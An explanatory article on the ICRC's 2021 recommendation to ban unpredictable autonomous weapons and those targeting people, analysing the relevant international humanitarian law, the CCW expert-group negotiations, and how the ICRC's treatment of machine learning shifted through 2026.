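# The ICRC's 2021 recommendation to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons

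## Autonomous weapons, the law of war and the forum where rules are made

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon system selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Navies and armies have had simple versions for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles and shells. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict and protects civilians, applies to these weapons as to any others, but no treaty deals with them as a class. States have been discussing in Geneva since 2014 whether one should. In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the independent humanitarian body that promotes and helps develop IHL, asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The request built on rules that already bound most states, and it went to a forum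 where a single government can block a decision.

### From activation to strike

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how an autonomous weapon works. After a person switches it on or launches it, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio emissions. Its software compares the readings with a target profile, a generalised description of the kind of thing its users want to hit, and the weapon strikes when the readings fit the profile. This description is broad because it doesn't require artificial intelligence. A landmine is a crude example, with a pressure plate as its sensor and anything heavy enough to trigger it as its target profile.

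The Harpy, a loitering munition made by the Israeli company IAI, is a more telling example. It is a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area and dives onto a radar when it detects one. IAI describes it as fully autonomous, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), which lists Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as reported buyers. Suppose an operator launches one towards a stretch of coast where the enemy has air-defence radars. The operator knows what type of target it will attack, roughly where it will fly and for how long. Which radar it hits, when and exactly where it strikes, and who is nearby all depend on which crew happens to be transmitting while the munition is overhead.

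*Target profiles* (2020), a paper by the British advocacy group Article 36, contrasts a commander who specifies where and when force will be used with a system that applies force to a "what". The ICRC (2021) distinguishes autonomous weapons from others in much the same way, by whether a person chooses the specific target. A remotely piloted drone that navigates by itself is therefore not an autonomous weapon, so long as someone picks what it fires at. The difference can be small in practice. Some armed forces have remote-controlled "sentry guns" that already pick out human targets and need only an operator's permission to fire, and a software upgrade or a change of doctrine could remove that requirement.

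The user's ignorance matters more in some settings than in others. A warship's gun that fires at anything approaching at missile speed over open sea is unlikely to hit a civilian. The ICRC found that most autonomous weapons now in service are used against military objects, for short periods, in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. The worry is about weapons that operate over wider areas and for longer, against more varied targets, in towns.

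### Machine learning and distribution shift

An engineer can write a target profile by hand, for example as a rule about radio frequencies, or create one through machine learning, which fits a model to data. To make a tank recogniser, developers collect many thousands of images, label each one "tank" or "not a tank", and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs mostly match the labels. The finished profile consists of those numbers, often millions of them, and contains no written rule that a lawyer or an officer could read. Buchan (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that even developers cannot always explain why neural networks, the most common models of this type, act as they do. Developers usually fix the numbers before anyone uses the system. If they let the numbers keep changing during operation, the weapon may come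 to behave differently from the version they tested.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers built and tested a model and the conditions in which someone uses it. Test results predict performance well only when the two are similar. A model that rarely errs on pictures of tanks in summer fields may do much worse in snow or smoke, or when it meets a type of farm vehicle that was not in its data, and it may assign high confidence to its wrong answers. Hand-written rules also fail in unfamiliar conditions, but someone who reads the rules can often work out beforehand which conditions will make them fail. War makes the problem worse because the enemy deliberately tries to create conditions in which the model fails. The ICRC does not use the term "distribution shift", but it points to spoofing, deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons, and concludes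 that all autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

### The law that already applies

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and has more than 170 parties. It requires parties to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which it defines in three subparagraphs. Subparagraph (a) covers attacks that the attacker does not direct at a specific military objective, such as firing an accurate rifle at random. Subparagraph (b) covers attacks with a weapon that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective", including weapons that strike blindly and, on the ICRC's reading, weapons too inaccurate for the circumstances. Subparagraph (c) covers attacks with a weapon whose effects nobody can limit as the Protocol requires.

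The wording of (c) is the least clear. In *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, an entry in its study of customary law, the ICRC concedes that the clause leaves open what limits it requires. It says state practice points to weapons whose effects cannot be controlled in time and space and are likely to strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its example, from a US Air Force pamphlet, is a biological weapon, which an attacker may aim accurately at a barracks but which spreads disease beyond it. An autonomous weapon might fall under (b) if its user cannot tell what will trigger it, and under (c) if, once active, it keeps striking beyond what the user could foresee or contain.

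Article 51(4) applies to attacks, each judged on its own circumstances. A related rule of customary law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. The test under that rule is whether armed forces could use the weapon lawfully in its normal or expected circumstances. A radar-hunting munition can pass this test, but an attack with it can still be unlawful if a commander sends it over a city where civilian equipment might trigger it.

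Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and tactics that minimise harm to civilians. They must hold back if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage (the rule of proportionality), and an attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The user of a guided bomb makes these judgements about a known building at a known hour, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to make them before activation, when the target and timing of each strike are still open. In the ICRC's view, the user must therefore be satisfied that every strike the weapon might carry out, over the whole area and period of its operation, would be lawful. That view rests on the disputed premise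 that the "attack" begins when a person activates the weapon, not when something triggers it. The ICRC acknowledges the disagreement but chooses activation because it is the last point at which a human can make the legal assessment.

Article 36 applies even earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". This legal review can keep a weapon out of service or attach conditions to its use. Reviewers cannot judge whether using a weapon would be lawful unless they can predict what it will do. Compliance is also poor. Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct such reviews.

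The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel is not a party either. Customary international law still applies to such states. It forms when states generally and consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, and it binds every state except those that persistently objected while the rule was forming. The Protocol's articles differ in how far they bind non-parties as customary law.

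The United States clearly accepts a customary ban on using weapons that nobody can direct at a military objective. The Lieber Institute's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual* (2024) recounts that in 1997 the Clinton administration told the Senate that a mines treaty's ban on indiscriminate use, worded much like article 51(4)(b), was already customary law for all weapons. The treaty has no equivalent of article 51(4)(c), so the 1997 statement does not settle the status of weapons with uncontrollable effects. The ICRC counts that clause as custom too, cites American manuals and statements in support, and found no official practice to the contrary. This evidence is decent, but thinner than the evidence for (b).

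The ICRC's study lists the precautions in article 57 as customary rules 15 to 21, which in the ICRC's view bind everyone, including the United States. It is hard to establish whether the United States accepts each rule as worded. *The Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities in Additional Protocol I*, a survey of American sources in a 2011 yearbook, reports that no single authoritative document lists the provisions of the Protocol that the United States regards as custom.

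The United States has declared that it does not regard article 36 as customary law. The U.S. Department of Defense reviews the weapons it buys, but as a matter of policy. Israel also carries out reviews and praises them, but does not call them a customary duty. Buchan sees these positions as a serious obstacle to treating the article as custom. He argues, as the ICRC does, that a duty to review follows from the obligation in the Geneva Conventions to "respect and to ensure respect" for IHL. In his view, this duty is narrower than the one in article 36, because it requires a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield, not from the first stages of research, and covers only IHL.

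### Why states listen to the ICRC

The ICRC cannot change any of this law, because states make treaties and custom grows from what states do and believe. But the organisation, which dates from 1863, originated the Geneva Conventions, and its mission includes promoting and strengthening humanitarian law as well as protecting and assisting the victims of war. States have also given it legal work. Its study of customary law stems from a recommendation, which the ICRC (1995) took up, that it prepare a report on the customary rules and circulate it to governments. Lawyers routinely use its publications. Buchan's article on legal review, for example, relies on the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol and its guide to conducting reviews.

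Governments are free to disagree with the ICRC. The Bush administration, for example, sent it a letter, published in 2007, that set out concerns about the customary law study. An ICRC recommendation is best understood as an expert opinion from a neutral body with long experience of war, which states may adopt, adapt or ignore.

### The Convention and its group of experts

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, according to *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026). The Convention is a framework, and its five protocols contain the rules on particular weapons. They are on weapons that injure with fragments invisible to X-rays, on mines and booby traps, on incendiary weapons, on blinding lasers and on explosive remnants of war. A prohibition of some autonomous weapons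 could become a sixth protocol.

The CCW's history offers precedents for both optimism and pessimism. In 1995, states adopted a protocol banning blinding laser weapons before they came into use on the battlefield. But the CCW only restricted mines, and most governments thought the rules too weak even after they were tightened in 1996. In 1997, those governments agreed a complete ban on anti-personnel mines in a treaty outside the CCW, without several of the major military powers.

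The CCW works by consensus, so any one member can block a proposal. The United States and Russia have done so more often than the smallest states. Drafts therefore tend towards wording that the most reluctant government will accept. But any text that is adopted has the agreement of the countries most likely to build the weapons.

The CCW took up autonomous weapons after human rights experts had raised the subject. A United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions did so in 2010, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a ban in 2012, and the next rapporteur urged national moratoriums in 2013 (Blanchard and Goussac, *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). Brazil and France then suggested that the CCW address the matter. Its members held informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016 on what they called lethal autonomous weapon systems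 (LAWS), and at the end of 2016 they set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Despite its name, the group is open to every member state. It first met in November 2017.

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, governments were divided into four camps by 2018. Some wanted a binding treaty, some preferred a political declaration, some wanted more discussion of how existing law applies, and others thought no further legal measures were necessary. They did agree on eleven guiding principles, which the GGE adopted in 2019 and the CCW's members endorsed that November. These affirm that IHL applies to LAWS, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and that the interaction between humans and machines should ensure compliance with the law. Another principle concerns legal reviews.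 In its *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), the United States proposed to build on the list by working out how IHL applies, which would help states conduct those reviews.

The principles are not binding, and none of them mentions predictability. The GGE's 2019 report came somewhat closer. It concluded that states must not use a LAWS that is "inherently indiscriminate", which any government could accept because it restates existing law. The report left open whether a weapon is inherently indiscriminate when its users cannot foresee what it will do.

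The group had two more years to produce recommendations for a CCW review conference in December 2021, but it lost much of the first to the pandemic. Reaching Critical Will's *2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* records that the June session did not take place and the November session was postponed. Delegates from only 56 of the 125 states then party to the Convention took part in the September session, in person or online, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). In April 2021 the chair, Ljupcho Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, issued a summary under his own authority because the group could not agree on a report. One point he thought might command consensus was that it is unlawful to use weapons whose effects users cannot limit in accordance with IHL, a rule already in article 51(4)(c). The four camps had not changed their positions since 2018. The ICRC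 had urged limits on autonomous weapons since 2015 but did not take a side on whether they should be legally binding until 12 May 2021.

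## What the ICRC proposed in May 2021

In April 2015 the ICRC asked states at the CCW to share the limits and conditions they placed on weapons with autonomous functions, including how much human control they required. In later years it suggested that agreed limits might cover a weapon's predictability, its types of target, the time and area of its operation, the situations in which forces use it, and human supervision. But as late as March 2019 it told the GGE only that autonomous weapons raised the question of whether states needed new "policies, standards or rules".

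### Two senses of predictability

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which grew out of a 2018 meeting with technical experts, distinguishes two senses of predictability. In the broad sense, predictability means knowing what will result from activating a weapon, and in the narrow sense, it means knowing the process by which the weapon works. Both differ from reliability, which concerns how often a weapon fails.

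An anti-personnel landmine is predictable in the narrow sense, because its mechanism is reliable and easy to understand, but unpredictable in the broad sense, because whoever lays it doesn't know who will step on it or when. The same is true of a munition that seeks out radars. Every autonomous weapon is unpredictable in the broad sense to some degree, because its surroundings trigger it. Complex software, especially machine learning, can also make a weapon unpredictable in the narrow sense. The ICRC submitted a summary of this analysis to the GGE as a working paper in August 2019.

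The ICRC also explained why it is hard to say how much predictability is enough. Testers cannot try every input a system might meet, or even know what share of its possible outputs they have seen, so any figure they give is an estimate. The ICRC could not say whether a self-driving car's software is predictable if it labels an object "94% pedestrian", or whether the figure must be 99.9%. It proposed reducing the problem by restricting the task, the surroundings, the area and the time of operation.

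In June 2020, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), concluded that users must control an autonomous weapon well enough to have "reasonable certainty" about its effects in an attack and to limit them as IHL requires. Some experts at the workshop behind the study expected better machines to overcome the legal difficulties one day, while others held that IHL demands human judgement in every attack, however good the machines become. Both groups accepted, as a minimum, controls on the weapon's settings, controls on the environment (keeping civilians out, for instance) and some form of human supervision.

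Boulanin and colleagues did not say whether these controls should become binding rules, standards or guidance. They advised against writing technical criteria into any of them, and thought it more promising to limit specific types of weapon and the circumstances of their use. Eleven months later, the ICRC proposed limits of this kind.

### The announcement

Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, presented the new position to diplomats in an online briefing on 12 May 2021. In *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, he announced that the ICRC was now convinced that limits on autonomous weapons should be legally binding. New rules would clarify how existing law constrains these weapons and supplement that law, partly to deal with ethical concerns. He asked his audience to imagine a weapon whose sensor reacts to civilian buses because they are similar in shape to soldiers'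 transport vehicles. It starts striking all buses over a wide area, and the user cannot switch it off. The user in this example knows what the weapon is for but has not foreseen that civilian buses also fit its target profile.

The ICRC recommended banning unpredictable autonomous weapons, banning autonomous weapons that target people, and limiting the design and use of the rest. Diplomats came to call this combination of prohibiting some weapons and regulating the others a two-tier approach. The ICRC described the unpredictable weapons as those "designed or used in a manner such that their effects cannot be sufficiently understood ...". The background paper issued with the position gives reasons for banning these weapons but does not define the terms in this description, so their meaning has to be inferred from those reasons and from what the ICRC wrote before and after.

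### "Designed or used"

The word "designed" covers weapons that would fail the ICRC's test anywhere because of how they are built, while "used" covers weapons that are acceptable in one place but not in another. The effects of a radar-hunting munition, for instance, are much easier to foresee over open sea than over a busy port.

In its background paper, the ICRC says that the people who must understand an autonomous weapon are those who carry out its legal review and those responsible for complying with IHL when they use it, which in practice means commanders and operators. It does not name designers, but engineers would have to give reviewers and users what they need to understand the weapon, or it would be illegal. Boulanin and colleagues had already described some of this work, saying that designers should think ahead to where forces will use the weapon, let the user restrict its operation,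 and build an interface that lets an operator understand its behaviour well enough to intervene.

The ICRC had to defend the word "designed" two years later, when the GGE agreed on a sentence that dealt only with use. In *Autonomous weapons* (2023), its statement on the outcome of the GGE meeting, the ICRC objected that states were missing an opportunity to prevent the development of weapons that would be unlawful by design.

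The 2021 recommendation does not list the acts it would forbid. The ICRC listed them in March 2024 in its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, which outlines the provisions of a treaty. The treaty would bar states from developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, transferring or using unpredictable autonomous weapons.

### "Effects"

The ICRC wrote "effects" rather than "functioning". Taken literally, this wording would require predictability in the broad sense. Suppose a navy tests an opaque image-recognition model for years and finds that a weapon controlled by it, when used on the open sea, hits only warships. Nobody can say how the model tells a warship from a ferry, but the navy has good grounds for predicting what the weapon will hit, so its effects are arguably predictable enough. A landmine's mechanism is easy to understand, but its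 effects on a village path are not predictable enough.

In the background paper, the ICRC goes beyond the literal reading and argues that if a weapon's functioning is opaque, neither reviewers nor users can reasonably determine whether it is lawful. On this view, they must understand how a weapon works to know its effects. This is plausible for a weapon that will meet conditions unlike those of its tests, but less obviously true in general. Doctors, for example, knew aspirin's main effects well enough while prescribing it for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked.

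The ICRC has since brought its wording closer to its argument. In its 2024 submission, the ICRC set two requirements. A human user must be able to understand, predict and explain how the weapon will function in any normal or expected circumstances, in particular what will trigger it to apply force. The user must also be able to predict and limit the weapon's effects. By 2026 the ICRC was asking for a ban on weapons whose "functioning and effects" nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The navy's weapon would be harder to defend under either version, although the navy's lawyers could reply that they know what triggers it, which is the part of its functioning that the ICRC cares about most. The change may be less deliberate than it looks, because in another passage of the 2026 paper the ICRC returned to "effects" alone and left out "or used".

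### "Sufficiently"

Without the word "sufficiently", the ban would cover every autonomous weapon, because the ICRC accepts that some unpredictability is inherent in all of them. The ban's scope therefore depends on how much understanding is sufficient, which the ICRC did not specify.

The ICRC gave some indication of how much users must be able to foresee. The background paper says they must be able to "reasonably anticipate" what would trigger a strike, and in 2024 the ICRC wrote of "a reasonable degree of certainty", which is close to the phrase in the SIPRI study. These phrases suggest that users know enough if they can apply the law, which means judging whether the weapon will strike military targets, whether civilian harm would be excessive, and whether they can contain the effects. Neither phrase sets a numerical threshold, and the knowledge required depends on the circumstances. For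 example, someone who sends a weapon into a city must foresee far more than someone who sends it over an empty desert.

The disadvantage of "sufficiently" is that two competent reviewers could disagree about the same test results, and nothing in the text would settle the matter. IHL already contains vague words, such as "feasible" and "excessive", so vagueness alone is no reason to reject the proposal. But those words mostly govern decisions about particular attacks, while "sufficiently" would also determine whether a state may own a weapon at all. Governments are likely to want a firmer standard for that.

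### "Understood, predicted and explained"

The ICRC said in 2024 that to understand a weapon's effects, a user has to know how its sensors work, how its target profile is defined, and what could happen in the circumstances of use, including errors and malfunctions. This understanding is useful even when a weapon has a good test record, because a user who knows why the weapon performed well can tell when conditions have changed so much that the record no longer applies.

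Prediction is the closest of the three to existing law. The rule of proportionality depends on the civilian harm an attacker expects, and an attacker who cannot foresee a weapon's effects cannot form a reasonable expectation of that harm.

"Explained" is the hardest term to justify, and it concerns strikes that have already happened. The ICRC reasons that if users could not anticipate what would trigger the weapon, they could not explain why it struck a particular person or object "in a manner that would allow holding perpetrators of IHL violations to account". The rules on indiscriminate attacks and weapons do not mention explanation, and either prediction or explanation is possible without the other. A landmine explosion is easy to explain afterwards but was impossible to predict, while the effects of the navy's weapon can be predicted but not explained. The demand for explanation therefore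 does not follow from the ban on indiscriminate weapons and must be justified separately, on grounds of accountability.

That support is real but limited. After a strike on a bus, investigators need to know whether the cause was a malfunction, a poorly defined target profile, enemy deception or a reckless commander. If nobody can tell, everyone involved can blame the software. But a commander's guilt depends largely on what the commander knew and intended when activating the weapon, and investigators can often establish that from orders, test reports and the legal review. Accountability seems to require a record of what the sensors measured and how the weapon classified it, but much less clearly requires an explanation of a model's inner workings.

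The ICRC's later texts do not resolve this. In 2026 the ICRC placed accountability outside the scope of its paper but kept the verb "explain", now arguing that using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain is tantamount to "blind firing". The comparison fits a weapon that nobody can predict, but a person who knows what a weapon will hit is not firing blind, even if they cannot explain its output.

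The wording leaves unclear whether a weapon must fail on all three verbs before the ban applies, or whether one failure is enough. The "and" in the 2021 text suggests that one is enough, as does the 2024 draft, under which the user must be able to do everything on the list. A strict reader could take the "or" in the 2026 text to mean that a weapon is unlawful only if it fails on all three. The ICRC is very unlikely to have intended that, since it would make the ban much narrower.

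### From ignorance to an express ban

The legal argument in the background paper is short. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. The people responsible for a certain weapon cannot reasonably anticipate what will trigger its strikes.
2. They therefore cannot control the weapon's effects or limit them as IHL requires.
3. A weapon whose effects nobody can limit in its normal or expected circumstances of use is indiscriminate by nature, and an attack with it strikes soldiers and civilians without distinction.
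4. Customary law already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature.
5. States should therefore rule out such weapons expressly, in a treaty.

The move from step 1 to step 2 is the most open to question. People can limit a weapon's effects from outside without knowing what will set it off. An army that fences and guards a minefield still cannot say what will trigger a given mine, but the fence keeps civilians away. The ICRC cannot object to this in principle, because its own proposals for the remaining weapons rely on limits of time and place. Step 2 therefore holds only where no such limit adequately controls the effects. This is not a problem for the 2021 wording, since a good fence makes the effects predictable enough. But the 2024 wording requires the user to understand both the weapon's functioning and its effects, so it would prohibit an opaque weapon even behind a fence, which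 goes beyond the existing rule.

Step 3 supports the word "designed" in the phrase "designed or used", but not the word "used". The customary rule on indiscriminate weapons does not cover the use of a generally lawful weapon in the wrong place, which falls under the prohibition of indiscriminate attacks in article 51(4). The background paper's argument for the ban does not draw on that prohibition, but the ICRC made the connection in its 2026 paper.

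Although these weapons are already illegal according to step 5, the ICRC argues that a treaty would help clarify which autonomous weapons count as indiscriminate, and would offer certainty and stability where practice might otherwise erode the protection of civilians. This is a good argument, since an express ban would settle whether an unpredictable weapon is inherently indiscriminate, which the GGE had left open in 2019. Maurer also recalled that states had made specific rules for new weapons before, in some cases preventively, as with exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers more than a century later.

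But a government that has not accepted the ICRC's view of unpredictability would be taking on new obligations, however the ICRC describes them. The test would depend less on what a weapon does and more on what people know about it. It would also apply at the design stage, where article 36 of the Protocol requires a review but does not itself forbid development. And it would add a duty to be able to explain the weapon's effects. For states outside the Protocol, a treaty would also give a firmer legal basis to the rule on uncontrollable effects, for which the evidence of custom is weaker.

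### The ban on targeting people

The ICRC also proposed banning autonomous weapons that armed forces design or use to apply force against persons. This ban would cover even weapons with predictable effects, such as a sentry gun that fires at every human figure that crosses a line.

The ICRC's main argument here is ethical. It argues that a decision to kill requires a person who deliberates, bears moral responsibility, recognises the dignity of the person targeted, and can choose not to fire even when the law permits it. A machine that matches sensor data to a profile does none of this, and the ICRC calls the resulting killing "death by algorithm".

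The ICRC also makes a legal argument for banning autonomous weapons that target people. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. People do these things in too many ways for any target profile to capture, and their status may change between activation and strike. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations. This is a weaker claim than that every such weapon is already illegal, so this ban goes beyond existing law more openly than the one on unpredictable weapons. The ICRC could point to the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines as a precedent. It also believed in 2021 that, apart from mines, nobody was yet using autonomous weapons against people, so states would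 have had little to give up.

The ICRC acknowledges that its ethical concerns extend to any autonomous weapon that endangers people, but on those grounds it recommends prohibiting only weapons that target people directly. A weapon that targets crewed tanks can also kill people, but it would be subject to the limits proposed for other autonomous weapons, provided that its effects are predictable enough.

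### Limits on the remaining weapons

For autonomous weapons outside both bans, the ICRC recommends a combination of limits:

- on targets, such as allowing only objects that are military by nature
- on the duration, area and scale of use
- on situations of use, such as allowing only places without civilians
- on the relationship between human and machine, so that a person can supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off

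The limit on targets addresses the risk that an object's status will change. A warship stays a military objective, but an ordinary vehicle is one only while the enemy uses it for military action. The vehicle may return to civilian use between launch and strike, and an identical one may belong to a family. Earlier versions of all four limits appear in the SIPRI study, and, according to the ICRC, armed forces already observed most of them in 2021. The phrase "such as" leaves states considerable room to choose other limits.

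These limits also affect which weapons count as unpredictable. A weapon whose effects nobody could predict over a town for a week may be predictable enough over open water for an hour. The ban on unpredictable weapons matters most for those whose design makes their effects unpredictable even under such limits.

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that they could comply with IHL better than humans do and hit their targets more precisely. The ICRC replies that humans use both kinds of weapon, so the comparison should be between people who attack targets they have chosen and people who release a weapon against targets they have not chosen. It adds that autonomy reduces precision because the user knows less about the eventual target. This argument is persuasive if precision means attacking the right thing, but less so if it means hitting whatever matches the target profile. The background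 paper has no data on whether the gain or the loss in precision is larger in practice.

### First reactions

The advocacy group Article 36 welcomed the structure of the proposal above all. In *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, published the following week, the group saw an emerging consensus that some systems should be prohibited and others regulated. It found the same structure in a recent opinion by the French defence ministry's ethics committee and in the treaty elements of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and hoped it would help people who had talked past each other for years. The group acknowledged that the French committee might propose different rules and terms, and the emerging consensus did not extend to which weapons are unacceptable.

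Article 36 also pointed to a United Nations panel's report on the fighting in Libya in March 2020. According to the panel, drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating forces, and the autonomous systems could attack without a data link to an operator. The passage Article 36 quoted does not establish that a Kargu-2 selected a human target by itself. If one did, the ICRC's belief that nobody was using such weapons against people was already out of date.

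Frank Sauer, a researcher at the University of the Federal Armed Forces in Munich, called the announcement "potentially game-changing" in Defense One's *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons*, because the ICRC's stance had greatly influenced the bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. By contrast, the same article reported that General John Murray, head of the U.S. Army Futures Command, had doubted that January that any human could keep up with a swarm of drones, and wanted a conversation about how much human involvement was really necessary.

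Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Defense One that many states were likely to look to the ICRC for guidance. He thought its position was nuanced and drew on both the advocacy groups, some of which wanted a total ban, and the American insistence on existing law. If the recommendations gained support, he expected states to debate what terms such as "unpredictable autonomous weapon" meant. The ICRC expected much the same, and had ended its background paper by inviting states to discuss "what exactly would fall under the purview" of its proposals.

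## Machine learning as the ICRC's example of an unpredictable weapon

In 2021, the ICRC named machine learning only in the background paper, not in the May recommendation itself, as one reason why nobody might be able to understand, predict and explain a weapon's effects. It has since discussed machine learning in speeches, appeals and legal papers, but its wording has varied. Under the broadest version, states would ban every autonomous weapon that relies on a trained model to select its targets, and under the narrowest, only weapons whose model keeps changing after activation.

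### From the background paper to the joint appeal

In the background paper, the ICRC says that machine learning makes the way a weapon works extremely difficult to understand, and therefore to predict and explain, "irrespective of its environment of use". The ICRC calls this "unpredictability by design".

Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, explains the phrase in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*. Machine-learning systems derive their own rules from data, so their behaviour depends heavily on the amount and quality of that data. A model that has learned to label objects doesn't understand what they are, so it may mistake one thing for something completely different in a way no person would.

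According to the background paper, a weapon's functioning could be opaque because the model is too complicated for anyone to follow, or because it changes during use in a way that affects the use of force, for example by altering its targeting parameters. The ICRC wrote only that weapons with machine learning "could" be opaque, not that all of them are.

Neil Davison, a scientific adviser at the ICRC and a co-author of the SIPRI study, was more specific. In *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, he singles out systems that continue to learn during use. He asks how a user could be reasonably certain that an attack would stay within the law if the weapon could learn how to identify targets while operating. He writes that the proposed ban would cover such weapons and "perhaps" all autonomous weapons controlled by machine learning. The ICRC used the same wording in its statement on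 the GGE's 2023 meeting, leaving open whether the ban would cover machine-learning weapons that do not learn during use.

Mirjana Spoljaric, who had succeeded Maurer as ICRC president, used stronger language. In *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference*, Spoljaric (2023) asked Latin American and Caribbean governments that February whether they would accept weapons triggered by "artificial intelligence software that writes itself". Her speech in Luxembourg on 26 April, published as *Risks from the unconstrained use of autonomous weapons in armed conflict*, lists weapons controlled by artificial intelligence among the developments that had led the ICRC to ask for new rules. It does not mention machine learning or propose a ban on it.

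Spoljaric and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, left out the "perhaps" on 5 October 2023, when they appealed to political leaders to negotiate a treaty by 2026. In the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*, they ask for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict. They give the example of weapons controlled by machine-learning algorithms, which they describe as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself", and they call allowing such control "an unacceptably dangerous proposition".

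This is the broadest statement the ICRC has endorsed. It makes no exception for models that developers freeze before use, or for weapons that operate far from civilians. But it is an example in a political appeal, and the rule it illustrates is narrower. A government could accept a ban on weapons with unpredictable effects and still deny that every trained model has such effects. The appeal also reduces the ICRC's test to prediction, leaving out understanding and explanation.

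"Software which writes itself" is a poor description of most trained models. Davison had been more careful, writing that the software writes itself "in a way". Developers usually stop training a model before anyone uses it, so an ordinary image classifier does not change in the field and gives the same image the same score every time. It is hard to predict how it will score an image unlike any that the developers tried. This is a serious difficulty, but it comes from a lack of evidence, which testing can partly remedy. "Fundamentally unpredictable" is a much better description of a model that keeps learning in the field.

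### Narrower wording since 2024

When the ICRC outlined treaty provisions for the Secretary-General in March 2024, it left machine learning out of the ban. It wanted the treaty's definition of an autonomous weapon to be neutral about technology, so that the rules would stay relevant as technology changed. In its notes on that definition, the ICRC says that an autonomous weapon may use machine learning but need not. In its reasons for the ban, it says that the ban would be particularly relevant to weapons that work in opaque ways, and that the concern would arise with machine learning, "the functioning of which can change after the commencement of an attack". The grammar leaves it unclear whether this means all machine learning or only the kind that can change after an attack begins.

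A month later, Spoljaric (2024) said in *Statement by ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric to the Vienna Conference* that the world could not allow "opaque machine learning algorithms" to control force in armed conflict. "Opaque" has the same ambiguity, since it could describe only some of these algorithms or all of them. Either way, she objected to their opacity, whereas the joint appeal had objected to machine learning as such.

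The ICRC position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* gives the most detailed legal treatment. The ICRC first issued it in October 2025, revised it that December and put the revised version online in 2026. As in 2021, the ICRC starts by arguing that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot understand and predict its effects. It is more concerned when machine learning allows the weapon to change after an attack has begun, because the weapon may then apply force in circumstances its user did not foresee. Complex swarms raise a similar problem if their members react to one another and produce behaviour that nobody planned.

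The ICRC then argues that nobody can know for certain how these systems will perform, so people would have to rely on probability distributions tied to the conditions they expect. It finds it difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate a weapon's effects on that basis, and concludes that such weapons would "likely be indiscriminate by nature".

The ICRC's conclusion holds for models that change during an attack, but its argument from probability is weaker, because it would also condemn many ordinary weapons if applied consistently. Artillery shells, for example, scatter around the point of aim, and gunners can allow for this because test firings have measured the scatter. When a model changes during an attack, nobody has measured the version now in control, so nobody knows which probability distribution applies.

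The paper is also inconsistent about scope. The legal analysis and the executive summary focus on machine learning that changes after activation, but the closing list of weapons likely to have unpredictable effects includes "those which incorporate machine learning", whether or not they change after activation. Governments could therefore cite the paper to support either a broad ban or a narrow one.

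In its 2026 *Frequently asked questions* on military artificial intelligence, the ICRC also describes a weapon as unpredictable if it incorporates AI in a way that makes its functioning opaque. It adds that effects nobody can adequately predict or control are more likely with "non-deterministic forms of AI". In its technical sense, "non-deterministic" would exclude the ordinary fixed classifier, which always responds to the same input in the same way. Randomness is also not the main problem, since a system that makes random choices with known odds can be easier to plan around than a deterministic one that nobody has tested in the conditions it will face, such as snow.

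By August 2026 machine learning was no longer among the ICRC's main requests. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC proposed two additional provisions for the group's draft: a ban on weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. It also asked states to keep the draft's requirements on predictability and explainability. The ICRC and the Secretary-General did not mention machine learning when they renewed their joint appeal that August.

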